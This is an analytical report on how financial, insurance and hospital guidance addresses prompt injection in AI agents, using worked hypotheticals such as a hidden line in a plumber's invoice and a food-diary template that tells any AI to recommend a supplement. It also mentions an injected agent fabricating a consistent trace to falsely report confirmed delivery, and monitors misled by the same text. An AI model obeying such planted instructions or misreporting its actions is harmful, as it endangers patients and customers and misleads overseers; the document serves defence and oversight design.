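The governance envelope has its own weakness. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated injection could make an agent fabricate an internally consistent trace. With the missing goods, the agent might falsely report that it had confirmed delivery. Boksic proposes keeping an independent record of the agent's requests to other systems, which would show whether it had queried the warehouse. This is a good idea, although Boksic has a commercial interest in it. For payments, a simpler safeguard would be to have the checkpoint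 query the warehouse itself.

The factor for unusual actions could catch some of the remaining cases, such as a supplier whose bills suddenly double. It only works if the bank already knows what normal activity looks like, and a patient attacker can stay close to normal. The engine also evaluates only actions that the firm has placed in scope, and a bank might include payments but leave out database searches. In one of the European Financial Services Round Table's examples, a claims agent looks up medical records that have nothing to do with the claim, which violates the policyholder's privacy even though no money moves.

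### The trials

Rajah & Tann Asia reports that companies have applied SAFR in three areas. In payments and treasury, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments to support compliance checks. In client engagement, they produce insights about clients and draft material for staff to use, within approved limits on content.

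Fintech News Singapore identifies the companies in the examples as Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with its subsidiary Bank of Singapore. All of them belong to groups that helped write the white paper, so the framework's first testers also had a hand in writing it. The reported benefits of efficiency, speed and consistency are reasons to use agents, but they don't show how the checkpoint performs against someone trying to defeat it. A useful trial would plant hidden instructions in invoices and client documents and publish how many harmful actions got through, with a separate count for those within the mandate.

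The wealth-management trials probably need this most. Software can check a payment's amount and account number, but a compliance assessment is mostly prose. An agent that leaves out a client's link to a sanctioned company has still stayed within its narrowly defined task, and the result is the same as with the loan file that was missing a court claim.

### Human approval and its limits

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) addressed agents in its draft report of 10 June 2026, on which Better Markets commented. The draft offers a "menu" of 12 sound practices and "strongly" encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them, but it doesn't aim to set an international standard. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) described the draft more forcefully, as a call for new controls as autonomous systems spread. The practices cover all kinds of AI,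 but the FSB considers some especially relevant to the autonomy of agents. These include human oversight in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy, and adding AI scenarios to cyber exercises. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) gave October 2026 as the expected date for the final report.

Human oversight is the hardest of these to apply to agents because of the volume of work. If a bank's agents propose 10,000 payments a day and the checkpoint escalates 2 per cent of them, people have to review 200, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. A stricter bank that escalated 20 per cent would need 100 hours of review a day, and its reviewers would soon be tempted to approve everything. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's recommendations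 on oversight.

AI monitors can read far more than people can, but hidden text that misleads an agent may also mislead its monitor. The European Financial Services Round Table proposes an independent "guard agent" to review high-impact actions, and wants the system to pause or switch to a restricted mode if the guard is unavailable. This is a sensible extra layer, but fixed rules should still determine whether a payment goes through, because the wording of an invoice cannot override them.

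JPMorganChase, which helped write SAFR, supported much of this in its response to the FSB. The bank favours giving agents the least access they need and checking riskier agents' authority when they act. It suggests firms study patterns of approvals and overrides to find reviewers who are rubber-stamping. It also recommends testing whether someone can induce a high-risk agent to act outside its authority. But it asked the FSB not to prescribe fixed technical requirements, partly because many of these practices are "nascent" and firms don't yet apply them uniformly.

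The request is reasonable for details such as how to build an agent registry, but less convincing for basic limits. Banks have long capped payments and required a second person to approve large ones, so a rule that a person must approve any agent's payment to an unapproved account wouldn't depend on immature technology. JPMorganChase has a stronger case for wanting policymakers to set minimum expectations for vendors, because a bank that buys an agent may depend on the vendor for the information and technical features needed to supervise it.

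### Agents that log in as the customer

All these checks depend on the bank knowing that an agent is acting. If a customer gives a personal AI assistant the password to a bank account, the assistant looks like the customer to the bank. No registry entry identifies it, no mandate limits it to certain payees, and it may be able to do anything the customer can do online. If hidden instructions on a web page hijack the assistant, the bank may have only its ordinary fraud checks to stop a resulting payment. In November 2026, MAS warned against giving agents account credentials.

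The alternative is to give the agent its own authority, with narrower limits. A list of agent controls published by the company LatticeFlow AI describes permissions that expire, that the agent can't pass on, and that never exceed those of the person who granted them. Mastercard demonstrated a related approach with DBS and UOB in Singapore, where an agent made a live purchase of a ride to Changi Airport. The agent used tokenised credentials, which replace the card number with a substitute that the card issuer can restrict or cancel, and a passkey verified the customer. An attacker who hijacked such an agent would get a restricted token instead of the customer's password, although this single booking was a demonstration and not a security test.

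## What do insurance associations require?

Insurers' trade associations require very little of a language model. The British guide mostly gives general principles, and other associations have mostly written about different subjects. State regulators in the United States and a professional body for actuaries in Australia provide more of the detail. Insurers also influence other firms' safeguards through the policies they sell.

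An example helps compare these routes. Suppose a home insurer's chatbot takes claims for water damage. It reads the plumber's invoice that a customer uploads and recommends a settlement to an adjuster, the employee who decides the claim. The policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks. A customer with a slow leak adds a hidden line to the invoice telling any AI system to report a sudden burst.

### What the associations have published

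The Association of British Insurers (ABI) launched its AI guide in February 2024 and describes it as the first of its kind for the sector. The guide is meant to help firms apply the UK government's five AI principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, safety, and "contestability and redress" (customers can challenge a decision and have it put right).

The guide goes a little further than the principles. It offers key questions, known risks and suggestions for good practice as a starting point (Kowalski, 2024, *ABI launches guidance on using AI responsibly*). Safety is the principle most relevant to the problem with the invoice, but on its own it doesn't require an insurer to remove hidden text.

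In a reply to the Financial Stability Board, Insurance Europe, the federation of Europe's national insurance associations, asked the board to recognise that many AI risks "are not entirely new", because insurers already manage model, operational and data risks under existing frameworks. It accepted that generative and agentic AI bring some risks of their own, and asked for proportionate, technology-neutral treatment.

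This argument works well for a pricing model that gradually becomes less accurate, a problem actuaries have dealt with for decades. It is weaker for prompt injection, which insurers' existing security checks weren't built to catch. A technology-neutral rule can still cover the attack, but somebody has to write the specific control against it.

The Geneva Association, an international body led by the heads of insurance companies, published *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), which explores how insurance could cover the risks other companies take when they use generative AI. Singapore's general and life insurance associations joined MindForge, so the most detailed guidance they have helped produce is shared with banks.

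### A questionnaire from US regulators

The NAIC, the body of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The bulletin guides insurers on using AI consistently with existing law, but it is not a model law or a regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams*.

The regulators have since been developing a questionnaire for examiners. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that they renamed it from the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" to the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" to reduce confusion about its purpose. The questionnaire isn't a certification, a rating system or a new law. The fifth draft, in the August meeting papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four exhibits, which examiners can shorten or adapt.

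| Exhibit | What the insurer provides | What this means for the water-damage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A | The number of AI systems and models in each area of business, with a separate column for generative and agentic models | It counts as a generative model with direct consumer impact, because it advises on settlements |
| B | A description of the insurer's controls and processes for AI | The insurer explains whether a person is involved, and how it finds and resolves errors |
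| C | Details of each high-risk model | The insurer gives the vendor, the model's limitations and guardrails, and the date and nature of its tests |
| D | The types and sources of data used in the model | The insurer lists data such as past losses and names any outside supplier |

The draft names LLMs only in a definition, as one kind of neural network, and does not mention prompt injection or adversarial testing. Exhibit C has a question on testing, but its examples are accuracy, declining performance, unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination. An insurer could answer it fully without ever testing its chatbot on an invoice containing malicious instructions. An examiner who knows about prompt injection can add a question, since each state may modify the form.

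The draft's two kinds of harm also fit this attack badly. An "adverse consumer outcome" is a decision that hurts a consumer and violates insurance standards, but the customer with the slow leak gains from the deception. A material financial impact must be large enough to affect an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. One false claim would be far too small, though thousands might be enough. The form would better suit the opposite attack, in which hidden text in a contractor's report makes the chatbot recommend rejecting a valid claim.

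Insurers also set their own criteria for "high-risk". If this insurer considers its chatbot a low-risk aid to the adjuster, it might leave the chatbot out of Exhibit C. The examiner can ask to see the risk assessment behind that choice. Under the draft, the assessment should cover the risk before any controls are applied.

Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, described stronger evidence at the working group's August meeting. For an AI agent, he would look for tests of its permissions, logs from which the company can reconstruct its actions, and a way to stop it and return it to a safe state. He would also want an example of a person changing the system's result. Insurers most consistently tell him that a human is in the loop, but they mostly say so in conversation, and he has seen little documentation. Even with good documentation, that answer would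 be weak here, because an adjuster who reads only the chatbot's summary will see a burst pipe.

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began testing the questionnaire in March 2026, and the pilot was due to run through September. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a stand-alone inquiry. The law firm Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* tells insurers to treat a request as "a de facto early exam-style inquiry" that may influence later examinations. The working group planned two rounds of public comment and hoped the NAIC would adopt the questionnaire at the Fall National Meeting.

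Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California's insurance department is also surveying insurers about their AI governance and outside vendors, with answers due on 30 December. The department will use the results to decide whether consumers need further safeguards.

The American Council of Life Insurers, whose members hold 93 per cent of the US life industry's assets, has mainly tried to narrow the questionnaire. In a letter of July 2026, it asked the regulators to remove Exhibit D and exclude statistical models with a transparent structure. The regulators kept both, although they now count the most common of those models in separate columns. The council had more success with the category of "other" operations, where the fifth draft's wording is almost identical to what it proposed.

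The council has a point that a transparent pricing formula doesn't need the same questions as an LLM. A shorter form might leave examiners more time for systems that are harder to understand. But the letter doesn't mention attacks or propose any questions about them.

### The actuaries' menu of controls

The most specific text on insurance comes from outside the trade associations. *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), from the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute, has separate lists of controls for customer chatbots and claims processing. The Actuaries Institute represents a profession rather than companies, but the paper has ties to the industry. Some of its authors' past clients are among the organisations it discusses, and 15 practitioners from banks, pension funds and insurers took part in a workshop that informed it.

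The paper defines prompt injection to include instructions in data that the model processes, which covers the invoice. It calls prompt injection the most significant security vulnerability in current LLM deployments and acknowledges that "there is currently no complete technical defence". It assigns the risk to the chief information security officer, who keeps it on the cyber register with a tag that brings it into the board's overall view of AI. This arrangement would help to close the gap that the Singapore banks' handbook left between data and security teams.

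The water-damage chatbot needs controls from both lists:

| Control | Likely effect on the hidden line |
|---|---|
| Input sanitisation | Could remove it, if the insurer applies the control to uploaded files as well as typed messages |
| Output filtering | Would probably miss it, because "the pipe burst suddenly" is a normal thing for a claim summary to contain |
| Penetration testing with attacks specific to AI | Could expose the weakness before launch, if testers plant instructions in invoices |
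| Verification of where outside data came from | Could catch it, if the insurer gets a copy of the invoice directly from the plumber |
| Comparison with a sample of claims assessed by people | Might show that the chatbot reports too many sudden bursts, but wouldn't necessarily catch this claim |

The paper describes the lists as a menu rather than minimum requirements, so an insurer could choose an output filter and skip the rest. It also warns against treating them as a checkbox exercise. Like JPMorganChase, it recommends that firms track how often reviewers override the system and investigate if overrides are almost nonexistent.

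A triage form determines how closely a firm should examine each system. The firm scores six features, such as the sensitivity of the data and the system's autonomy, from 1 to 4, and the highest score sets the level of scrutiny. A claims chatbot that handles medical records would score 4 for data sensitivity, so it would need board approval before launch even if its other five scores were low. Averaging the scores could hide that risk. But like the US banking questionnaire, the form records whether data comes from users or the public and fails to score it.

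The paper also estimates what an attack might cost. In one example, a customer manipulates a chatbot into giving financial advice that the firm is not licensed to give, then loses money by following it.

| | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss in any quarter | 10–25% | 1–3% |
| Cost of an incident | A$500,000–5 million | A$100,000–1 million |

Multiplying the two rows gives a rough expected loss:

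expected loss per quarter = chance of a loss × cost of an incident

The controls would reduce the expected loss from A$50,000 to A$1,000 using the lower figures, and from A$1.25 million to A$30,000 using the higher ones, a factor of 40 to 50. That is a lot to expect from controls that are mostly filters and a better-protected system prompt, and the paper cites no test results for the reduction. The method is still useful because it lets a board compare prompt injection with other risks in money terms. An insurer should replace the "after" figures with results from its own red team.

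In a second example, a bank's agent can open accounts and transfer money. The paper puts the most weight on a "deterministic authorisation boundary", a separate software check on irreversible actions, much like the SAFR checkpoint.

Such a boundary might fail if the bank builds in an exception. In the paper's example, the exception lets the agent help customers in hardship outside business hours. An attacker who talks the agent into using it has partly bypassed the boundary, and the possible loss rises back towards the original worst case of more than A$10 million. An insurer could easily create the same weakness after a storm, when thousands of people need emergency payments and nobody wants to make them wait for a second check.

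### Requirements through insurance contracts

Insurers can also set standards for the firms that buy cover from them. A company that applies for cyber insurance usually has to answer questions about its security, and the answers can affect the price or whether it gets a policy. The underwriter, who makes that decision, could ask about LLMs in as much detail as any handbook. The Actuaries Institute and UTS paper includes a suitable question about defences against prompt injection and adversarial testing in its checklist for AI vendors.

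The wording of an underwriter's questions would matter. A firm with a poor filter can honestly answer "yes" when asked whether it screens for prompt injection. A request for the results of its latest test against instructions hidden in documents would be harder to satisfy and more informative.

Insurers can also exclude AI losses altogether. In the past, Fenwick explains, ordinary policies often covered these losses without mentioning AI. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology liability policy might pay for a software error. This left insurers and policyholders unsure what a policy covered, and insurers are now adding explicit terms, more often to exclude AI losses than to cover them.

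The most widely discussed exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy wordings. They took effect in January 2026 and apply to commercial general liability policies, which cover a business that injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as libel. One form, CG 40 47, excludes all three kinds of harm when they arise from generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Another, CG 40 48, excludes only "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel.

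Verisk's exclusions define generative AI broadly enough to cover any LLM chatbot. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big I, the US association of independent insurance agents, quotes the definition as any machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Verisk drew partly on NAIC definitions, so language that regulators wrote for supervising insurers has helped insurers limit what they pay.

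Each insurer decides whether to use the forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that more insurers were filing with state regulators to use them.

An exclusion doesn't require anyone to adopt a control. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, makes no exception for well-tested systems, so a firm with excellent defences loses the same cover as a firm with none. Some firms may respond by avoiding generative AI or buying separate AI cover. Insurers that sell that cover have a reason to ask about controls, because they will pay for the failures.

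These forms would matter to the home insurer if, for example, its chatbot falsely told a customer that the plumber was a known fraudster and the plumber sued for libel. If the insurer's own liability policy includes CG 40 48, it may have to pay the damages itself. The forms wouldn't matter in the invoice case, because general liability insurance covers claims by other people and wouldn't normally pay for the insurer's loss on the slow leak anyway. The insurer would need a crime or cyber policy to cover that loss, and the underwriter could ask how the chatbot handles uploaded invoices before selling one.

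## What do healthcare associations require?

Hospitals in the United States can draw on two main sets of industry guidance, and only one deals directly with prompt injection. The set from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) mainly covers how a hospital should govern its AI. The set from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, which brings health companies together to advise the government on security, names the attack and lists controls that a hospital "must" have, although both sets are voluntary.

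Suppose a hospital's AI assistant reads the messages that patients send through the hospital's website. It can open attachments and look up a patient's medicines, and it drafts replies that a nurse edits or approves. A patient on a blood thinner writes that she feels tired and attaches a food diary made from a template she found online. The template's maker sells a herbal supplement and has hidden an instruction in the file for any AI system to recommend the supplement. Some herbal supplements are dangerous when taken with blood thinners.

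### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, by the Joint Commission and CHAI, is short, high-level guidance for organisations that use AI tools, not for the companies that build them. CHAI (2025) announced it on 17 September 2025 as the first instalment of its work with the Joint Commission. The guidance has seven elements, and the last column of this table applies each one to the food diary.

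| Element | What the hospital should do | Possible effect on the food diary problem |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and governance | Make specific people responsible for AI and keep the board informed | Someone answers for the assistant, but may not know about prompt injection |
| Privacy and transparency | Protect patients' data and tell them when AI directly affects their care | The patient knows that AI helped write the reply and may question it |
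| Data security and data use | Encrypt data, control access, scan for vulnerabilities and plan for incidents | Very little, because the patient is entitled to send the file |
| Quality monitoring | Ask vendors how they tested a tool, then keep checking its results | Staff might notice the same supplement in several replies |
| Safety reporting | Report harm and near misses confidentially to an independent body | Other hospitals could learn about the template |
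| Risk and bias assessment | Look for risks before and after launch, and ask vendors about known limitations | A reviewer could raise prompt injection |
| Education and training | Train staff to use each tool and recognise its limits | The nurse could learn to question product recommendations |

The guidance doesn't mention prompt injection or require adversarial testing. Its nearest requirement is regular security assessments and vulnerability scans. An ordinary scan looks for known faults, such as software that needs an update. The assistant could pass such a scan and still follow the hidden instruction, because its software has no fault of that kind.

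Confidential reporting could help more than the scans. One popular template might reach patients at dozens of hospitals, and each hospital might see only one or two odd replies. An independent body that received all the reports could spot the pattern. But reporting depends on somebody noticing the first odd reply and suspecting that it is more than an ordinary AI mistake.

### The playbooks and the certification

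The Joint Commission and CHAI promised playbooks with baseline controls, followed by a voluntary certification, and both now exist. CHAI (2026) released the playbooks on 27 May 2026, after workshops and working groups with more than 150 participants. They cover policy, organisational structure, resources, the AI life cycle, risk assessment, data, outside suppliers, and training.

The Joint Commission launched its certification the following week. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists five areas that it covers: governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring and validation, and transparency and training. The programme certifies hospitals and health systems, not individual AI products, so a hospital could earn the certificate for good governance while using an assistant that nobody has tested against malicious attachments.

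CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides from July, summarises the playbooks for community health centres. The slides don't mention prompt injection, but they describe a tool for rating risk with 11 factors for patient safety. The message assistant would rate as high risk for its closeness to patients, and as low risk for human oversight as long as a nurse reads every draft.

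None of the 11 factors covers whether outsiders can supply text to the model. The US banking questionnaire and the Australian actuaries' triage form have the same gap. CHAI's separate list of data and technology risks includes "AI Model Security Vulnerabilities", where a reviewer who already knows about prompt injection can record it.

Digital Health Insights' *CHAI launches work group to write healthcare cybersecurity playbooks* (2026) reported in September that nearly 100 participants were working on further guidance, due by the end of the year. Their main concern is attackers who use powerful new models to break into hospitals. Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, gave the example of a defensive AI agent that responds to an intrusion within milliseconds. Such an agent would have nothing to detect in the food diary, because the patient sends the file through the normal channel. The group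 also plans material on finding and reducing risks within an organisation, which could cover such a case.

### What the model card asks about security

A model card is a standard form on which a vendor describes an AI product for its customers. CHAI (2024) published a draft of its version in November 2024. CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, the web page where vendors can submit completed cards to a public registry, still described the card as a draft two years later.

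On CHAI's model card, the vendor describes the product's intended use, known risks, training data and any underlying foundation model, then reports test results under three headings: usefulness, fairness, and safety and reliability. "Security and privacy" is one of CHAI's five principles for responsible AI, but the card has no results heading for it. The card has one line for security practices or accreditations, "if applicable", with examples such as SOC 2 and ISO.

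These accreditations mostly concern how a company manages information security. A SOC 2 report, for example, gives an auditor's opinion on matters such as who can access customers' data. A vendor could receive a favorable report and still sell an assistant that follows instructions contained in a PDF it is asked to read.

CHAI's completed example covers an Aidoc product that flags possible bleeding in brain scans. The performance section reports that, in a study of 220 cases, the product detected 96 per cent of the bleeds and correctly cleared 95 per cent of the other scans. The security entry lists three ISO standards and a SOC 2 report, but describes Aidoc's risk management only in general terms, without test results. That may be adequate for this product, which classifies images and doesn't follow written instructions, but it would be a poor template for a company selling an LLM. CHAI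 has said that generative AI examples will follow.

A hospital can ask a vendor to report an attack success rate in the card's safety section, which has fields for the type of test, the data and the result. CHAI recommends a new card whenever the foundation model changes and suggests that users ask for an updated one every year. Both practices would be useful for prompt-injection results, which may not hold after a model change.

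### Tests on medical models

Two peer-reviewed experiments from 2025 give some idea of how easily models follow injected instructions in a medical setting. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, in JAMA Network Open, reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models, across 12 clinical scenarios. Half of the conversations included injected text designed to produce an unsafe recommendation, and the injection succeeded in 102 of 108 attempts (94 per cent). The researchers also tested three of the strongest models of the time in a single pregnancy scenario, with five conversations each, and the injection succeeded in 14 of 15. That sample is too small to rank the models, but it suggests that paying for a stronger model didn't solve the problem.

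*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, in Nature Communications, reports 594 attempted attacks on four models that process both images and text. All four were susceptible. Some of the injected instructions were inside the medical images, in a form that a person would not easily notice. A hospital's scanned letters and faxes are also images, so software that strips invisible text from PDFs could miss an instruction that is part of the picture.

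Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the rates are a poor guide to what a hospital would see in late 2026. The experiments also tested models alone, not complete hospital systems with filters and a nurse. The experiments still give a hospital good reason to ask for results on the exact system it plans to use.

### The coordinating council's controls

The Health Sector Coordinating Council outlined its plans for AI cybersecurity guidance in November 2025 in *Health Sector Publishes Previews for A.I. Cybersecurity Guidance* (2025). Its *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) followed in April and covers a hospital's dealings with a vendor, from justifying the purchase to retiring the product.

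The most relevant text is the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026), released on 1 June. Its three lead authors came from Google, the hospital group McLaren Health and the company Censinet. The American Hospital Association (2026), the hospitals' trade association, called the guide "a must-read" for healthcare organisations and their suppliers in a notice.

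In the council's guide, "must" marks a baseline requirement, "should" a strongly recommended practice, and "may" an optional extra. The guide is voluntary, but a hospital that adopts it should turn every "must" into an internal rule it can enforce.

The guide names both direct and indirect prompt injection. The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers the indirect kind particularly dangerous in healthcare, because hospitals routinely take in faxes, outside records and portal messages that they don't control. For LLMs, it states that controls against prompt injection must include four things:

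- cleaning the input
- protecting the system prompt
- validating the output
- keeping instructions separate from data

This is firmer than the Australian actuaries' list of options, from which an insurer can choose freely. But the guide's section on generative AI is less firm. It includes input filtering and the separation of instructions from data among the controls that hospitals "should" implement, and a hospital that wanted to do less could cite that section.

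The guide requires systems to keep instructions and data separate, which no current LLM can do reliably. It doesn't specify how much separation is enough, so two auditors could disagree about whether the same system complies.

The council mostly recommends testing rather than requiring it. For systems with High or Critical risk, it recommends red teaming before launch, after significant model updates and at least once a year. Testers should try prompt injection and jailbreaks, and see whether they can extract patients' data, obtain harmful clinical recommendations or reach systems the model isn't authorized to use. The red-teaming section doesn't set an acceptable attack success rate.

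Hospitals without their own testers can use a vendor's independent report, but the council wants them to add targeted tests of local connections and injection routes. This is good advice because a vendor may have tested the assistant thoroughly on typed messages but never connected it to the hospital's portal, where a separate program extracts text from attachments.

Small hospitals may miss the council's most useful vendor question, which is about defences against prompt injection. It is in an "enhanced" set for systems with Medium risk or above, but the council's minimum controls for small hospitals include only the "essential" set. That set includes a request for evidence of penetration testing but doesn't mention injection. Small hospitals could therefore learn the least about this attack, even though they depend most on their vendors. A small hospital can avoid this by choosing questions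 based on the system's risk instead of its own size.

### Scoring the message assistant

A hospital decides whether the red-teaming recommendation applies by scoring a system from 0 to 3 on five factors. Two sensible reviewers could score the message assistant differently:

| Factor | Lower reading | Higher reading |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on patient safety | 1, indirect, because a nurse checks the draft | 2, moderate, because the reply may contain medical advice |
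| Influence on clinical decisions | 1, it informs the nurse | 2, it shapes what the nurse tells the patient |
| Autonomy | 1, a person approves each draft | 1, a person approves each draft |
| Sensitivity of data | 2, it handles patients' records | 3, it handles them on a large scale |
| Risk of bias | 1, possible | 1, possible |
| Total | 6, Medium | 9, High |

The council recommends red teaming for the second result but not the first. The policy template in the same guide rates systems by description instead of points, and a system is High if it influences clinical workflows and handles a significant amount of patient data. The assistant would probably meet that description, so a hospital could rate it differently depending on which part of the guide it used.

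The score also omits the assistant's access to tools. It counts autonomy, but the council itself warns that a system with little autonomy and access to tools may be more dangerous than a more autonomous system without them. The score also doesn't reflect whether strangers can send the system text, which is what makes the food diary example possible. A hospital would do well to red-team any system that reads outside documents and can access patients' records, whatever its score.

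### The hidden line meets the controls

The injection controls apply to the assistant at any risk level. Protecting the system prompt helps little here because the template's maker doesn't need to know the hospital's instructions. The table shows the likely effect of the other controls, along with three more of the council's requirements and recommendations.

| What the hospital does | Wording | Likely effect |
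|---|---|---|
| Cleans the input | Must | Could remove the hidden line, but might miss an instruction in visible small print or inside a scanned image |
| Separates instructions from data | Must | Makes the model less likely to follow the line |
| Validates the output | Must | Could flag the supplement as unsafe with a blood thinner |
| Gives an agent only the access it needs | Must | Prevents changes to the patient's medication list, but not bad advice |
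| Has a person approve an agent's messages to patients | Should | The nurse may notice the recommendation and remove it |
| Red-teams the system | Should, at High or Critical risk | Could expose the weakness before launch, if testers plant instructions in attachments |

Output validation is probably the best of these at preventing the most dangerous outcome. The council lists automated drug-interaction checks as one option. These can compare the supplement with the patient's medicines in an ordinary database, which the hidden line can't influence. They would work only if the database included the supplement, and they would miss a harmless but useless product, which the hospital would then be promoting on a stranger's behalf.

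The nurse could catch both kinds of product, but may be approving many drafts and looking mainly for medical mistakes. A polite sentence about a herbal remedy for tiredness might go unnoticed. The hospital could highlight any draft that names a product missing from both the patient's record and the hospital's list of approved medicines. The guide doesn't require this check, but it would be cheap and would work even if the model followed the hidden line.

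If the hospital lets the assistant send some replies itself, more of the council's requirements apply because the assistant then deals directly with patients. The assistant must identify itself as AI and give patients a clear way to reach a clinician. The hospital must also prevent it from giving specific diagnoses, prescribing medicines or advising patients to stop a prescribed treatment. It must test these limits too, which was only recommended when a nurse was involved.

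Even this mandatory test could miss the food diary. Recommending a supplement isn't a diagnosis or an instruction to stop treatment, and most people wouldn't call it a prescription. The assistant could therefore respect all three limits and still send the patient dangerous advice. A hospital should add its own limit on recommending products, and test it with attachments as well as typed questions.

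The hospital also has to decide which replies can go out without approval. The council lists communication with patients among the actions that should have human approval when an agent takes them, but it allows Medium-risk systems to take "pre-approved routine actions" with periodic review. Confirming an appointment is clearly routine, but an assistant that sorts messages automatically might mistake a question about tiredness from someone on a blood thinner for a simple lifestyle question.

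If a bad reply reaches a patient, staff following the council's incident procedures take the assistant out of the clinical workflow and preserve its settings and logs before anyone fixes it. They then work out which patients received affected replies, over what period, and whether any need urgent care. In this case, they could search stored attachments for the same hidden text, if the hospital kept them. Before the assistant returns to use, the hospital must find and fix the cause and validate the model again.

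The hardest judgement left to the hospital is how much remaining risk to accept. A rough estimate needs three numbers:

expected harmful replies = hostile attachments × attack success rate × share of bad drafts that nurses approve

If 300 patients send in the template, the model follows the hidden line 10 per cent of the time, and nurses approve 20 per cent of the resulting drafts, about six patients will receive the recommendation. If better defences cut the attack success rate to 1 per cent, the expected number would fall below one. The hospital can measure the attack success rate by red teaming and the nurses' approval rate by slipping test drafts into their queue. It has no control over how many patients send in the template, which depends on how popular the template becomes.

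## How are deployments tested against the handbooks?

Under the handbooks, firms that deploy a model do most of the testing themselves and are rarely asked to publish the results. Outside testers have examined some systems, but the examinations set up for insurers and hospitals mainly cover governance and records. Even a perfect score can be weak evidence that a model will resist attacks, because many tests use a fixed list of prompts and real attackers can change theirs.

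### Who does the checking

In a self-assessment, the people responsible for a system answer questions about it. In internal validation, a separate team in the same firm tests the system. In third-party testing, an outside company does similar work. In an examination, a supervisor or accreditor reviews the firm, usually starting from records that the firm supplies.

These checks could produce different findings about the loan summariser from the Singapore case. A self-assessment might record only that the bank has an input filter. A validation team could upload a loan file with hidden text and see whether the filter catches it. An outside tester could do the same without worrying about delaying the launch, although the bank would normally choose and pay the tester. An examiner could ask for all the results, but would first have to know that hidden text is a threat.

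| | Banks | Insurers | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The adoption questionnaire in the US framework | Each insurer's own rating of which models are high-risk | The Health Sector Coordinating Council's risk score |
| Internal validation | Red teaming under the Singapore handbook, often by a team other than the developers | Tests that the insurer describes in the NAIC questionnaire | Red teaming that the council recommends for riskier systems |
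| Third-party testing | A bank's chatbot in a Singapore pilot | Penetration testing, an option on the Australian actuaries' menu | A medical summariser in the same pilot |
| Examination | Supervisors' ordinary examinations | Twelve states' trial of the NAIC questionnaire | The Joint Commission's certification of a hospital's AI governance |

Some of these checks are only recommendations, and nobody publishes how many firms follow them. But the Singapore pilot and the NAIC trial took place, and hospitals can now apply for the Joint Commission's certificate.

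The Financial Stability Board's draft practices would make independent checks more routine in finance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such checks, summarised the relevant parts in its response to the draft. A separate risk team would assess important systems, auditors would check that work, and firms would keep testing separate from development. The draft also discusses outside certification and pooled audits, in which several firms share the cost of examining one supplier. The company wants each high-risk deployment to have a written conclusion that identifies the system, the conditions it may operate in and the evidence.

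Few test results are public in any of the three sectors. The Association of Banks in Singapore doesn't ask banks to publish their red-team findings. Answers to the NAIC questionnaire go to an examiner, so policyholders learn little from them. The model cards in CHAI's registry are public but have no heading for security results. The main exception is the Singapore pilot, which published a case study for each of its 17 applications.

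### Project Moonshot

The Singapore banks' handbook refers readers to Project Moonshot for ready-made test data. Moonshot is open-source software from the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Singapore agency IMDA. It combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, with tools for red teaming.

To run a benchmark, a bank connects Moonshot to its model or application. Moonshot then sends it prompts from a dataset, which also includes the correct answers where they exist, and scores the replies using a metric such as accuracy or toxicity. The foundation calls a dataset and metric together a "recipe", and a themed set of recipes a "cookbook".

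Moonshot can convert a score into a grade from A to E. In a sample recipe for toxicity in the AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot-data*, any score from 0 to 19 earns an A. Using the same bands for attack success rate would be dangerous, because a bank's payments assistant could obey 19 of every 100 hostile instructions and still get the top grade. The bank can set narrower bands, and Moonshot also logs each prompt and reply, so a reviewer can find failures that the grade hides.

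For red teaming, a tester can send the same hostile prompt to several systems at once. Attack modules generate more prompts automatically, and other tools add earlier conversation to a prompt. IMDA's newer version can also run tests automatically whenever a firm updates its application. Its first tests are for applications that answer users' questions, so they suit a customer chatbot better than a loan summariser.

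The Association of Banks in Singapore said in its handbook that the guardrails would become part of Moonshot, to improve the tool's "banking-specific evaluation capabilities". This had apparently not happened a year later. In January 2026, the AI Verify Foundation's *List of Cookbooks* had test sets for medical questions and legal summarisation but none for banking or insurance. In June 2026, the foundation was still giving Tamil and medical tests as its examples of specialised sets.

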